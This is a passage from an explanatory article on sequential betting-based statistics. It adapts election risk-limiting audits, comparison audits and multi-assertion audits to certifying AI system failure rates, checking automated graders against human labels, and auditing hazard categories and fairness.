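When the machines report exactly the right share, ALPHA's flexibility means the auditor has to check more ballots. In the 55% contest, the increase is 2% with d at 1,000 and 37% with d at 10. It rises to between 36% and 76% in the very close contest, where the auditor needs a precise estimate and takes a long time to get one.

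ALPHA's advantage is much larger when the reported share is wrong. Stark says that its average sample was in some cases up to five orders of magnitude smaller than BRAVO's. The contest with a true share of 60% and a reported share of 70% shows how such a figure arises. ALPHA averages 195 ballots with d at 10, while at least one BRAVO audit passed 10 million, about 50,000 times as many. This ratio compares ALPHA's average with BRAVO's worst runs. By the calculation with h from the previous section, at least about 8% of BRAVO audits in this contest would never stop, so a higher limit in the simulation would have made the ratio even larger.

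### What it costs to certify a system at 4%

An AI system that fails on 4% of items meets a 5% threshold, but only just. To work out the cost of certifying it, suppose first that the tester somehow knows the rate is 4% and bets accordingly. The logarithm of her score then rises by an average of

0.04 × ln(0.04/0.05) + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.95) = 0.00113

per item. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two failure rates. It measures how much evidence an average item gives that the rate is 4% rather than 5%. It is zero if the rates are equal, and for small gaps it grows roughly with the square of the gap. Dividing ln 20, the total she needs, by the unrounded divergence gives about 2,660 items. That is more than ten times the cost for a system at 2%, and for one at 4.5% the figure is about 11,000.

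By Wald's result, this is the ideal sample size when sampling with replacement. A real tester will need more items because she doesn't know the true rate. Her estimate is always slightly off, so she loses some growth on each item. On average, this loss equals the divergence between the true rate and her estimate. The loss per item shrinks as she learns, but the losses add up over the test.

The next table gives the sample size at which ALPHA's score reaches 20, first for a sample with exactly five failures (about 2%) and then for one with exactly 4% failures. As long as the truncation never applies, the score depends only on the numbers of passes and failures, not their order.

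| How the tester chooses her estimate | Sample with five failures | Sample with 4% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2% | 249 | never |
| Starts at 2%, d = 1,000 | 253 | about 9,100 |
| Starts at 2%, d = 100 | 270 | about 5,300 |
| Starts at 2%, d = 10 | 308 | about 6,200 |
| Fixed at 4% | 398 | about 2,660 |

With d at 100, the tester needs 21 extra items if her guess of 2% was right. She can also certify a system that the fixed guess would never certify, though this takes about twice the ideal sample. A better starting guess removes only part of that excess. If she starts at the correct 4% with the same d, she still needs about 4,400 items, because her estimate fluctuates with the early results.

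A tester can also hedge instead of estimating the failure rate. Waudby-Smith and colleagues divide the starting money among many gamblers, each of whom bets a different fixed fraction of her money, and track the total. Each gambler's game is fair, so the combined game is also fair and the total obeys the same bound. Suppose four gamblers assume failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% and start with 25 cents each. The total reaches $20 no later than when one of them has multiplied her share by 80. That takes about 360 items on average if the true rate is 2%, and about 3,900 if it is 4%. When the tester can name a few plausible rates in advance, hedging among them can require fewer items than estimating the rate from scratch.

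Their preferred version, SqKelly, gives more of the money to gamblers whose stakes suit narrow margins. In Stark's simulations of a contest with 20,000 ballots in which the winner had 55% of the vote, SqKelly needed 587 ballots on average without using the reported shares. A version of Wald's test needed 578 when its alternative was the true 55%, but 14,260 when its alternative was 70%.

### A pool that runs out

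Those 14,260 ballots were most of the pool, but every audit in that simulation finished. The simulated auditors sampled without replacement, so they never drew the same ballot twice and eventually ran out of ballots. ALPHA and RiLACS allow sampling without replacement, but BRAVO's original form doesn't.

The only change is that the auditor recalculates μ before each draw. If the pool has N items with an average of μ under the null hypothesis, their scores add up to Nμ. Subtracting the scores already seen leaves the total for the remaining items, so the null average for the next draw is

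(Nμ − sum of the scores so far) / (number of items left).

If a benchmark has 1,000 items and the threshold is 5%, the null hypothesis is that the system fails at least 50 of them. If the tester has graded 200 items and found four failures, the null can be true only if at least 46 of the other 800 items are failures, a rate of 5.75%. After 500 items with ten failures, the required rate is 40 in the remaining 500, or 8%. As long as the system does better than the threshold, this required rate keeps rising, and each further pass is stronger evidence against the null. With an estimated failure rate of 2%, a pass after 500 items multiplies the score by 1.065, compared with 1.032 at the start.

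Sampling without replacement saves few items at first. If the tester stakes everything and sees no failures, she can certify after 57 items, compared with 59 when she samples with replacement. If she bets that the pool contains exactly 20 failures and sees four in her sample, she can certify after 202 items instead of 219.

For the system at 4%, sampling without replacement makes a much bigger difference. The ideal number of items with replacement, 2,660, is more than twice the size of the pool. But suppose the pool contains 40 failures and the tester bets on exactly that number. If her first 750 items include 30 failures, as they would in a representative sample, her score is about 22 and she can certify. Under the null hypothesis, the last 250 items would have to include at least 20 failures, while she is betting on ten. She again needs somewhat more items if she has to learn the rate.

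A finite pool also lets the tester reach some conclusions with certainty. Once she has seen 951 passes, at most 49 items can be failures, so the null hypothesis is impossible. Stark's algorithm then sets the score to infinity, whatever it was before. With 40 failures in the pool, this happens at about the 991st item on average. She can also stop once she has found 50 failures, because she then knows that the system misses the threshold. For a system that fails on 10% of the pool, that takes about 500 items on average. She always has her answer by the 1,000th item, so the test can't go on forever, as BRAVO audits sometimes do.

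This certainty applies only to the items in the pool, and only if each item has one fixed result. A tester who samples without replacement should therefore store the system's output for each item, or at least grade only one output per item.

### Partial credit

BRAVO requires each result to take one of two values, but many graders also give scores in between, like the one half for an invalid ballot. ALPHA accepts such scores without any change because its proof requires only that they lie between 0 and u.

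Suppose a grader scores half failures as 0.5. With an estimate of 98% against a null of 95%, a half failure multiplies the running score by 0.716, midway between the multipliers for a pass and a failure. It takes about 11 passes to offset a half failure and about 30 to offset a full one, so two half failures lower the running score less than one full failure does. When two systems have the same average score, the one whose results vary less is therefore certified sooner. A system that half fails on 4% of items takes about 182 items on average, while one that completely fails on 2% takes 247.

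Partial credit also changes the certificate's claim to one about average severity. A system that half fails on 9% of items has an average severity of 4.5%, which is below the threshold. If a half failure is unacceptable, the grader has to count it as a full one. The scale also needs a fixed worst score, so a measure with no upper limit, such as financial damage, works only if the tester caps it.

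### Sequential tests of language models

Sequential tests for language models differ in how they use earlier results. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses those results to decide which question to grade next. Its algorithm divides the test set into groups of questions on which the model seems to perform similarly, placing each ungraded question in the same group as the graded question most similar to it. It then calculates an interval for each group, draws the next question from the group that adds most to the overall uncertainty, and repeats these steps until the combined interval is narrow enough.

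The algorithm was tested on GPT-4o and three smaller models, using the MMLU, MATH and AlpacaEval benchmarks. For GPT-4o on MMLU and MATH, it needed 30–40% fewer questions than the full test set when the allowed error was 1.5 times the full set's. To match the full set's precision, it needed only 5–10% fewer. On AlpacaEval, where the groups it found were less useful, it needed only about 10% fewer questions even with the larger error allowed.

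Cer-Eval's intervals come from general inequalities for averages instead of from bets, and they are wide. In 20 repetitions of each experiment, every interval contained the true value, although the method allows a 5% chance of error. For a system with a 4% failure rate, the algorithm requires roughly 27,000 items to narrow the interval to one percentage point on either side, with all items in one group. That is ten times the ideal number for showing that the rate is below 5%. Good grouping can reduce the number of items, but it would need to do so about tenfold to match that ideal.

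The grouping also weakens the guarantee, because the same grades determine both the groups and the intervals. *CELEUS* reports an experiment with artificial data in which Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the promised 5%. This shows that the 5% guarantee can't be relied on, but the experiment was designed to expose the weakness, so it doesn't measure how often the intervals fail on ordinary benchmarks.

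*CELEUS* also lets earlier results influence which item comes next, but it corrects for this. Items with more uncertain results get a higher chance of selection, and the new information from each selected item is divided by its probability of selection. Items with a higher chance of selection therefore count for less, which keeps the average correct. *CELEUS* also uses a smaller model to predict the results of ungraded items. It bets on the corrected values by the same rules as RiLACS. In the artificial test, its final interval missed the true value only 2.1% of the time.

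The main experiments measured how many items each method had to grade to produce an interval five percentage points wide. The table gives the medians.

| Benchmark | Items in pool | Standard betting, uniform sampling | *CELEUS* without guesses or selective sampling | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

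The method keeps more than half of its saving on each benchmark even when it samples uniformly and does not use the smaller model, so a tester who cannot reliably predict failures could still get much of the benefit.

Hsu and Shekhar examine the choice of questions more directly. They use the records of earlier models to predict the chance that a new model answers each question correctly, and compare two ways of turning those predictions into a test. The first resembles BRAVO. For each possible average score, it takes the predictions as the alternative hypothesis and the closest set of probabilities with that average as the null, and multiplies likelihood ratios. No other valid test statistic grows faster if the predictions are right, but its growth rate falls in proportion to the divergence between the predictions and the truth, as it does in ALPHA when the tester's estimate is wrong.

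The second is a betting test that uses the predictions only to reduce random variation, so wrong predictions do it less harm. However, it is sensitive to uneven sampling. If some questions are very unlikely to be selected, their results need very large weights, and the gambler has to keep her bets small in case one of those results goes against her.

They tried both tests on artificial sets of 500 questions, with several rules for choosing the next question. With the betting test, a rule that picked the questions expected to make the score grow fastest did much worse than drawing questions uniformly at random, even when the rule was given the true probability of a correct answer to every question. In five further scenarios that used predicted probabilities, no rule was always best, and the betting test with uniform sampling was competitive in all of them. The work is preliminary and uses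 no real benchmark results, so it can't settle how the rules compare in practice. But it gives a tester little reason to start with anything more complicated than the uniform draw that election officials already use, and there is much stronger support for adjusting the bets as results arrive than for adjusting which questions to ask.

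## Comparison audits: checking an automated grader against human labels

BRAVO uses only the reported result from the voting machines. A comparison audit also uses cast vote records, which many machines store to show how they read each ballot. If these records are accurate, the audit requires far fewer ballots than a polling audit like BRAVO. An AI tester with an automated grader can use the same method to need fewer human labels.

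### Checking the records

Officials first export the records and commit to them, for example by publishing them. They then add up the records to check that the totals give the reported winner. If the totals don't, the result fails the audit before anyone looks at a ballot. Otherwise, officials draw records at random, find the matching ballots and read them by hand, to test whether errors in the records could have changed the winner. Stark compares this to auditing an expense report by checking the addition, then checking a sample of the expenses against the receipts.

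*Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) measures each error by how much it helps the reported winner. With ballots scored as before (1 for Alice, 0 for Bob, one half for anything else), a record's overstatement error is its score minus the score of the ballot itself. It is 1 if the machine recorded a vote for Bob as a vote for Alice, one half if it recorded a blank ballot as a vote for Alice, and negative if the error hurt her. The true average score is the recorded average minus the average overstatement. If the machines report 55% for Alice and 45% for Bob, Alice won exactly when the average overstatement is below 0.05.

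Stark's framework, SHANGRLA, which can also check several claims at once, turns this into a claim about an average above one half. Each sampled ballot gets a new score,

B = (1 − ω/u) / (2 − v/u),

where ω is the overstatement error, u is the highest score a ballot can have (here 1), and v is the reported margin (here 0.10). The average of B over all ballots is above one half exactly when Alice won, so officials can test it with ALPHA or any other valid test of an average. In this contest, a correct record scores 0.526, a blank ballot recorded as a vote for Alice scores 0.263, and a vote for Bob recorded as a vote for Alice scores 0.

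### Why the sample grows with 1/margin

Suppose officials multiply their running score by 1 + 1.5(B − 0.5) after each ballot. A correct record multiplies it by 1.039, so 78 correct records in a row take it past 20, while BRAVO needs 598 ballots on average for the same contest. A vote for Bob that the machine recorded for Alice cuts the score by three-quarters, which takes about 36 more correct records to offset.

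In a polling audit, the data are noisy even if the machines made no mistakes. Almost half the ballots in this contest count against Alice, and the only evidence for her win is the small excess of votes for her. Distinguishing an excess of v from random variation requires a sample size proportional to 1/v². In a comparison audit, every correct record gives the same score, which is above one half by an amount roughly proportional to v. If all the records are correct, the scores don't vary, so the required sample size is proportional to 1/v.

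Counting the errors needed to change the winner leads to the same conclusion. Machines can create a false 10-point lead only by misrecording at least 5% of the ballots. If they did, the chance of drawing 59 correct records in a row is below 5%. This is the zero-failure test with a 5% threshold, applied to voting machines.

At a 1% margin, a comparison audit with the same bet needs 797 correct records, while polling takes about 59,900 ballots on average. Real records contain a few errors, which raise the number needed for a comparison audit. In *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) simulated comparison audits with about two errors per 1,000 records, half of them in the winner's favour. At a 1% margin in Connecticut, 1,020 ballots were enough in 90% of the simulated audits.

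### An automated grader in place of the voting machine

Now suppose an automated grader, often another language model, labels every output in a pool and marks 2% of them as failures. People then label a random sample of the same outputs. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0,

true failure rate = grader's failure rate + average of (human label − grader label).

The average on the right is over the whole pool, and the sample gives evidence about it. The difference is 1 when the grader missed a failure, −1 when it raised a false alarm, and 0 when the labels agree. This difference is the same as the overstatement error, with a pass in place of a vote for Alice.

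If the threshold is 5%, the system misses it only if the average difference is at least three percentage points. To use a betting test, the tester scores a missed failure as 0, an agreement as 0.5 and a false alarm as 1. The average score is then half of one minus the average difference, so the null hypothesis is that it is at most (1 − 0.03)/2 = 0.485. With a bet of 1.5, each score X multiplies the running score by

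1 + 1.5(X − 0.485).

An agreement multiplies the test statistic by 1.0225, a missed failure by 0.2725 and a false alarm by 1.7725. The tester can certify the system after 135 straight agreements. Each missed failure takes about 58 more agreements to offset, while a false alarm raises the statistic as much as about 26 agreements do.

The grader's accuracy affects how many human labels the audit needs, but not the risk limit. If the grader misses so many failures that the true failure rate is 5% or more, the chance that the running score ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%.

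### Why the gain is smaller near a 5% threshold

For the system with a 2% failure rate, polling takes 247 human labels on average if the tester guesses the rate correctly, so a perfect grader saves a little under half of those labels. The table also shows other cases. The comparison-audit figures assume a bet of 1.5 and no errors in the records or the grader's labels.

| Case | Distance from the limit | Average sample, polling | Sample, comparison |
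|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 55–45 | 5 points | 598 | 78 |
| Election, 53–47 | 3 points | 1,663 | 131 |
| Election, 50.5–49.5 | 0.5 points | about 59,900 | 797 |
| AI system at 2%, threshold 5% | 3 points | 247 | 135 |
| AI system at 3%, threshold 5% | 2 points | 613 | 202 |
| AI system at 4%, threshold 5% | 1 point | 2,659 | 401 |
| AI system at 0.04%, threshold 0.1% | 0.06 points | about 12,800 | about 6,700 |

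The 53–47 contest and the system at 2% are both three points from their limits, and comparison costs almost the same for both. The difference is in polling, which costs nearly seven times as much for the election. If p is the limit and d is the distance from it, polling takes roughly

2p(1 − p) × ln(1/α) / d²

items when d is small. The factor p(1 − p) measures how much single results vary. It is 0.25 at an election's limit of 50% but only 0.0475 at a threshold of 5%, because nearly all the results are passes. Comparison removes the variation between results, and there is much less of it to remove when failures are rare. The advantage still grows as the failure rate approaches the threshold, so the system at 4%, which was so expensive to certify by polling, is also where a good grader helps most.

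If a system almost never fails, an automated grader may not reduce the number of human labels needed. A tester who stakes everything can certify the system by polling after 59 straight passes, but a comparison test with a reported failure rate of 2% needs at least 99 agreements. The comparison test has to show that the grader misses failures in fewer than 3% of outputs, which is harder than showing that the system fails on fewer than 5%.

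For the same reason, testing against a very low threshold takes many human labels even with an automated grader. Suppose the grader labels millions of outputs and reports a failure rate of 0.04%, and the threshold is 0.1%. People still have to rule out that it misses six failures in every 10,000 outputs. That takes about 5,000 human labels, even if none of them disagree with the grader's and the audit uses the largest possible bet.

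### What a poor grader costs

The next table varies the grader's errors, given as shares of the whole pool, and keeps the grader's reported rate at 2%, the threshold at 5% and the bet at 1.5. The polling figures again assume that the tester guesses the true rate correctly.

| Missed failures | False alarms | True failure rate | Average human labels, comparison | Average human labels, polling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
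| 0 | 0 | 2% | 135 | 247 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 163 | 247 |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 206 | 247 |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 440 | 247 |
| 1% | 0 | 3% | 332 | 613 |
| 2% | 0 | 4% | may never certify | 2,659 |

The grader in the fourth row misses every failure and flags only good outputs, so using it is worse than having no grader. At a true rate of 2%, the comparison test needs fewer labels than polling only if the grader catches more than about a third of the failures. In the last row, the bet is too large for the number of missed failures. With a bet of about 0.7, the test would need roughly 1,540 labels, so adjusting the bet as results arrive, as in ALPHA, makes sense.

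In the third row, the grader is wrong on 2% of outputs, so it is exactly as accurate as the system it grades, and it saves only a sixth of the labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a general result from Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that correcting a grader's labels with human ones saves at most half of the human labels when the number of labels is fixed in advance and the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

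A tester who doesn't know how good her grader is can hedge by averaging tests that give different weights to the grader's predictions, a method by Park, Zecchin and Simeone that Zhou and colleagues describe. The simplest version splits the starting money equally between the comparison test and polling, and both use the same human labels. One of them then has to reach 40 instead of 20, which takes about 23% more labels than the better test would have needed alone.

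False alarms do much less harm than missed failures. Suppose a cautious grader catches every failure but also flags many good outputs, so it reports a 6% failure rate when the true rate is 2%. In an election, records that contradicted the reported winner would end the audit at the first step, but the AI tester can continue. The average difference now has to be below minus one percentage point, so an agreement slightly lowers her score and a false alarm raises it. With a bet of 1.5, she can certify the system after about 200 labels on average, still fewer than with polling.

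### What has to be fixed beforehand

The guarantee requires the grader's labels to be fixed before anyone knows which outputs people will check. If the grader's operator could correct the labels of the sampled outputs, every comparison would agree and the tester would learn nothing about the rest. To commit to the labels, the operator can publish them, or a cryptographic fingerprint of the label file, before the draw. The tester may still improve the grader during the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that the error guarantee holds if the predictions used for each draw depend only on earlier draws. After every update, the tester has to recalculate the grader's average over the whole pool.

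The grader's rate and the human sample must also come from the same pool. Suppose the grader marks 2% of requests in January's logs as failures, but people label a sample from February's logs. In February the system fails on 6% of requests, and the grader catches every failure. The human labels all agree with the grader's, so the tester certifies the system after 135 of them, even though its failure rate is above the threshold. The formula would have given the right answer if she had used the grader's rate for February.

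Some outputs may be missing. In an election, Stark requires a trustworthy upper limit on the number of ballots, since otherwise any number of uncounted ballots could exist. When officials draw a ballot they can't find, they score it as a vote for the loser. An AI tester can likewise count a lost output as a failure, whatever label the grader gave it. If 1% of the outputs are missing and the grader had passed them all, counting them as failures raises the average number of labels from 135 to 332, but it doesn't increase the risk.

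As in polling, the human labels count as the truth.

### Choosing which outputs people label

Zhou and colleagues extend the comparison test to model updates. A prompt's outcome is 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise, so the average outcome over the pool is the change in accuracy. Their method, SOLD, decides whether this change is an improvement, a deterioration or within a chosen tolerance. A language model judge assigns a probability to each possible outcome for every prompt, while people label prompts one at a time.

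Each human label gives an estimate of the change in accuracy:

judge's average prediction + (human outcome − judge's prediction) / r.

Here r is the prompt's chance of selection relative to uniform sampling. Under uniform sampling, r is 1 and this is the comparison-audit formula. Statisticians call such estimates prediction-powered, because automated predictions cover the whole pool and a few trusted labels correct them. SOLD bets on these estimates as a comparison audit bets on its scores. It runs four tests at once, two at each end of the tolerance. A wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true hypotheses, so each test must reach 2/α, or 40 at a risk limit of 5%.

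Zhou and colleagues show that Neyman allocation, a standard method for samples of fixed size, can work very badly in a betting test. It concentrates labels on the prompts where the judge is unsure, to minimise the variance of the estimate. Suppose the judge gives a 99% chance that only the new version answers a certain prompt correctly. Neyman allocation rarely selects that prompt, so its outcome would carry a large weight if selected. The gambler then has to keep every bet small, as in Hsu and Shekhar's betting test, even if the judge is never wrong.

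SOLD instead sets a minimum chance of selection for every prompt. The more a prompt's true outcome could disappoint compared with what the judge predicted, the higher this minimum is, in direct proportion. By the same reasoning, if a pass/fail grader has already flagged an output as a failure, a human label cannot lower the system's score. A tester can therefore count all flagged outputs as failures without sampling them, and the certificate remains valid.

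The experiments compared SOLD with several alternatives. The simulations used pools of 3,000 prompts, a tolerance of five percentage points, and judges that were 84.1% to 99.9% accurate. A second test replayed four updates of Llama and Mistral models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and the answer key in place of human labels. The table gives the average number of labels each method used, relative to SOLD.

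| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Judge with uniform sampling | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Judge with an equal mixture of Neyman and uniform sampling | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Judge with Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |
| Uniform sampling without a judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |

Most of the reduction in labels comes from the judge's predictions, and a tester gets it with uniform sampling. Choosing the prompts carefully reduces the number of labels by roughly another quarter on MMLU-Pro and by less in the simulations. These results are somewhat more encouraging than those of Hsu and Shekhar, who found little benefit from choosing questions adaptively. But a bad selection rule can greatly increase the number of labels needed. In the hardest simulated case, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels when the judge was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 when it was 99.9% accurate. SOLD's labels fell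 from 1,535 to 518 as the judge's accuracy rose from 84.1% to 99.9%.

The third test used EVOUNA, a collection of answers from five question-answering systems. Human annotators had marked the answers as correct or incorrect. The judge combined two language models and agreed with the annotators on 95.1% of the answers. Uniform sampling without a judge needed 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD.

SOLD's advantage depends partly on the judge's probabilities being reasonable. When these probabilities were extremely overconfident in the simulations, SOLD needed almost twice as many labels unless it refitted them to the human labels collected so far. Wrong decisions were very rare. They are most likely when the true change is exactly at the tolerance, and in that case SOLD without refitting made one wrong decision in 5,000 runs. In most of those runs, SOLD had collected labels for every prompt that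 could matter before the test reached a decision, so the answer was known for certain.

### Audits that need fewer records

Comparison audits reduce hand reading, but they require records that officials can match to individual ballots. Many American voting machines don't produce them, so officials have to scan the ballots again. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2024), in *Adaptive Risk-Limiting Comparison Audits*, report that creating the records took about six times as long as the audit itself in a Rhode Island pilot. In Connecticut's pilot, it took 99% of the time.

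Fuller and colleagues propose creating records of individual ballots only for the batches that the audit samples. Officials start with the machine's reported totals for every batch. They draw a batch at random, have its records created and check that these add up to the reported totals. After this check, they draw a record and compare it with its ballot. Fuller and colleagues prove that this gives essentially the same protection as an ordinary comparison audit with the same number of ballots. At a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, officials would have to create 78% of the records in Connecticut but only 22% in Florida, which has many more batches. At a 10% margin, the shares fall to 11% and 2%.

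An AI tester might want to do the same if her automated grader is expensive to run, for example because it reads long transcripts of an agent's work. She can do so only if someone has already committed to a failure count for each batch. A company that publishes monthly failure counts could provide these, but a tester with a new pool usually has none, so she has no reported rate to correct with human labels.

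The method in the 2026 paper by Fuller and colleagues also reduces the work of counting all the ballots for the manifest and searching for particular ones. Officials can estimate the size of each batch by weighing it, then count a random sample of batches exactly to check the machine's figures. In California, at a 3% margin, they would count about 21,000 ballots instead of 16 million. The number of ballots they compare with records rises from 263 to 836, but the estimated total work falls from about 14,000 hours to 32.

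To avoid searching, officials draw a paper ballot at random, read the identifier printed on it and look up the matching record. At a 1% margin in Connecticut, this takes 55% fewer ballots than polling. But if several ballots share an identifier, they all lead to the same record. Other records can then have no matching ballot, and officials who start from the paper will never find them. The audit therefore also tests for duplicate identifiers, using a sample whose size grows with the square root of the number of ballots.

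AI testers have the same problem if they sample outputs from the raw logs and then look up the grader's labels. An operator could lower the reported failure rate by adding passing labels for outputs that don't exist. No sample drawn from the logs would include those labels. Sampling from the list of labels avoids this, because a label without an output counts as a failure.

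## Certifying several groups or hazards from one audit

A low overall failure rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a pool covers ten hazard categories of equal size, and a system fails on 20% of the malware prompts but never in the other nine categories. Its overall failure rate is 2%, so a tester can certify it against a 5% threshold after about 247 items. To rule out such a weakness, she has to test a separate claim for each of the ten categories. Election officials also have to test several claims when a contest has more than two candidates.

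### One claim for each pair of candidates

Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob and Carol. She really won if she got more votes than Bob and more votes than Carol. Stark calls each of these two claims an assertion. The assorter, or scoring rule, for the claim that Alice beat Bob is the same as in a two-candidate contest, with a vote for Carol counting as one half. If voters choose three winners from eight candidates, each winner has to beat each of the five losers, so there are 15 assertions.

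In Stark's SHANGRLA framework, every assertion has its own null hypothesis, and officials can stop before a full count only after rejecting all of them. The framework reduces audits of most voting systems to the same statistical problem, testing an average, so a better test for an average improves all of these audits.

A supermajority contest needs only one assertion. If the winner must get more than a share f of the vote, a vote for the winner scores 1/(2f) and any other vote scores 0. If an AI system must pass more than 95% of the time, a pass scores 0.526 and a failure scores 0, and the average score is above one half exactly when the failure rate is below 5%. Each hazard category therefore needs one assertion, so ten categories need ten.

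For some voting systems, the assertions are stricter than necessary. In instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates and officials eliminate the weakest ones in turn. If all the assertions for such a contest are true, the reported winner won, but she can also win when some are false. In that case, the audit leads to a full count even though the outcome is right.

### Why ten tests need no correction

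Statisticians usually demand stronger evidence from each test when they run several, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. A SHANGRLA audit tests every assertion at the full risk limit. Suppose the reported outcome is wrong. Then at least one assertion is false, say the one with null hypothesis j. Officials can stop early only if they reject all the nulls, including j, so

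P(all nulls rejected) ≤ P(null j rejected) ≤ α.

The argument works for any number of assertions. It doesn't require the tests to be independent, so officials can use the same ballots for all of them. With ten hazard categories, the chance of a false certificate is highest, at 5%, when one category is exactly at the threshold and the others are so good that they almost always pass. If all ten were at the threshold and the tests were independent, the chance that all ten passed would be about one in ten trillion.

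The argument applies only when the tester claims that every assertion is true. If all ten categories are at the threshold and she announces that at least one is safe as soon as any score reaches 20, she has up to a 40% chance of being wrong. She also can't drop a category after seeing its results. If two categories are at the threshold and she drops whichever one fails to pass, her chance of issuing a false certificate rises to nearly 10%.

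Valid tests exist for these other claims. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) tests whether at least a given number of reported seat winners really won by multiplying the running scores from different seats. For hazards, suppose the claim is that at least eight of the ten categories are below the threshold. If the claim is false, at least three categories are not below it, so the tester can certify the claim once the product of the three lowest scores reaches 20. Each category needs its own sample because multiplying scores from the same items can invalidate the guarantee.

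The table compares how many items each claim requires when every category fails on 2% of items and the threshold is 5%. It assumes that every score grows at its average rate. In practice, the lowest scores lag behind, so the first two claims require more items than the table shows.

| Claim | Required score | Items per category |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are below the threshold | Each score reaches 20 | 247 |
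| At least eight are | The product of the three lowest reaches 20 | 82 |
| At least one is | The product of all ten reaches 20 | 25 |
| Every category on a list chosen from the results is | Each listed score reaches 200 | 436 |

The last row divides the 5% risk among the ten categories, so that the chance of any false entry on the list stays below 5%. A less strict option is to limit the expected share of false entries. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) does this with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, flagging groups that a model treats worse than a set tolerance allows. The guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples of fixed size.

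An election audit avoids the correction because the machines have already reported a winner. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* considers audits that have to discover the winner from the sample. With ten candidates and a risk limit of 0.1%, this takes 17 ballots even if all of them are for the same candidate, whereas confirming a winner reported in advance would take ten. The tester can get the same advantage by stating, before she sees any results, which categories she expects to pass.

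### Ten hazard categories

If each category has a true failure rate of 2%, the ten tests need about 247 items each on average, or 2,470 in total. Half of the tests finish within 188 items, but the slowest of the ten needs about 590 on average, and the overall certificate can't be issued until that test finishes.

A fixed budget per category therefore works badly. With a cap of 250 items, each category passes about 68% of the time, so all ten pass only about 2% of the time. Even with a cap of 500, the chance that all ten pass is below 50%. A shared budget works better, because the tester can use items left over from quick categories on slow ones. The guarantee also holds if she chooses the order as she goes, so she can start with the category she trusts least.

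One weak category can require more test items than all the others combined. If malware has a failure rate of 4% and the tester sets the bets for that rate, malware alone takes about 2,660 items, compared with 2,220 for the other nine categories together.

### When one sample can serve many claims

Election officials rarely need to examine as many ballots as separate audits of each contest would require in total. A ballot may list contests for governor, senator and mayor, and Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018) note in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* that the same sample can be used to audit more than one contest. If ten contests appear on every ballot, the total sample is only as large as the contest needing the most ballots requires.

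A system's response to a malware request doesn't show how it handles questions about self-harm, so the ten hazard tests usually need separate items. Tests can share items when a grader can score one output on several criteria. For example, she could check every medical summary for invented facts, missing warnings and private details. If outputs fail each of ten such criteria 2% of the time, and the failures are independent, the tests need about 590 outputs on average instead of 2,470, though the grader still has to make many judgments.

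Every prompt has to give the system a real chance to fail, though. If only a tenth of the prompts could lead to malware and the grader passes the rest, a 20% failure rate on the relevant prompts becomes a 2% rate overall. SHANGRLA avoids this problem by giving a ballot that doesn't include the contest a neutral score of one half. An irrelevant output scored this way leaves the running score unchanged but still uses up a draw.

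Sampling only the relevant items is more efficient. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) recommends this for contests that appear on only some ballots, but warns that officials can't trust the machine records to identify those ballots, so they need an independent count of how many ballots contain the contest. Stark's method treats a ballot missing from the records like one officials can't find, and counts it against the winner.

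A program that sorts prompts into hazard categories creates the same difficulty. Suppose it lists 1,000 malware prompts, of which the system fails 20, but an independent count suggests there could be up to 1,010. The tester adds ten imaginary prompts and counts them as failures, which raises the failure rate to about 3% and the average sample size to about 613. If the independent count were 1,050, the failure rate would be 6.7% and she could not certify the system. The sorting has to be very accurate because every missing prompt counts as a failure and the threshold is small.

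### Samples from separate groups

A tester may also need separate samples to support a single claim. In Colorado, counties with 98.2% of the voters could compare individual ballots with machine records, but the others could not, so a statewide audit had to combine two kinds of evidence. Ottoboni and colleagues treat the two sets of counties as strata, groups that officials sample separately.

A wrong statewide result could come from a large error in one stratum or smaller errors in both. SUITE considers every way of dividing the error between them. For each division, officials calculate a p-value in each stratum and combine the two. They stop only if the combined p-value is at or below the risk limit for every division. With two strata and a risk limit of 5%, the product of the two p-values must be at most about 0.0087, so a p-value of 9% in each stratum is enough.

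An AI tester could use this design if she has an automated grader for public conversations but can't run it on confidential ones. The resulting certificate would cover the average failure rate across both strata. A low rate in one could offset a high rate in the other, so the certificate doesn't replace separate claims about each.

### Fairness audits

Fairness claims often require every group to do nearly as well as the best one. US agencies use the four-fifths rule as a rough check on hiring. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a procedure that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, below the 80% the rule requires.

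New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to publish such ratios for certain automated hiring tools. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these bias audits in *Auditing the Audits*. They point out that the law sets no minimum ratio and that missing demographic data could hide violations. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 90%. If it also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women, the ratio would be 75%.

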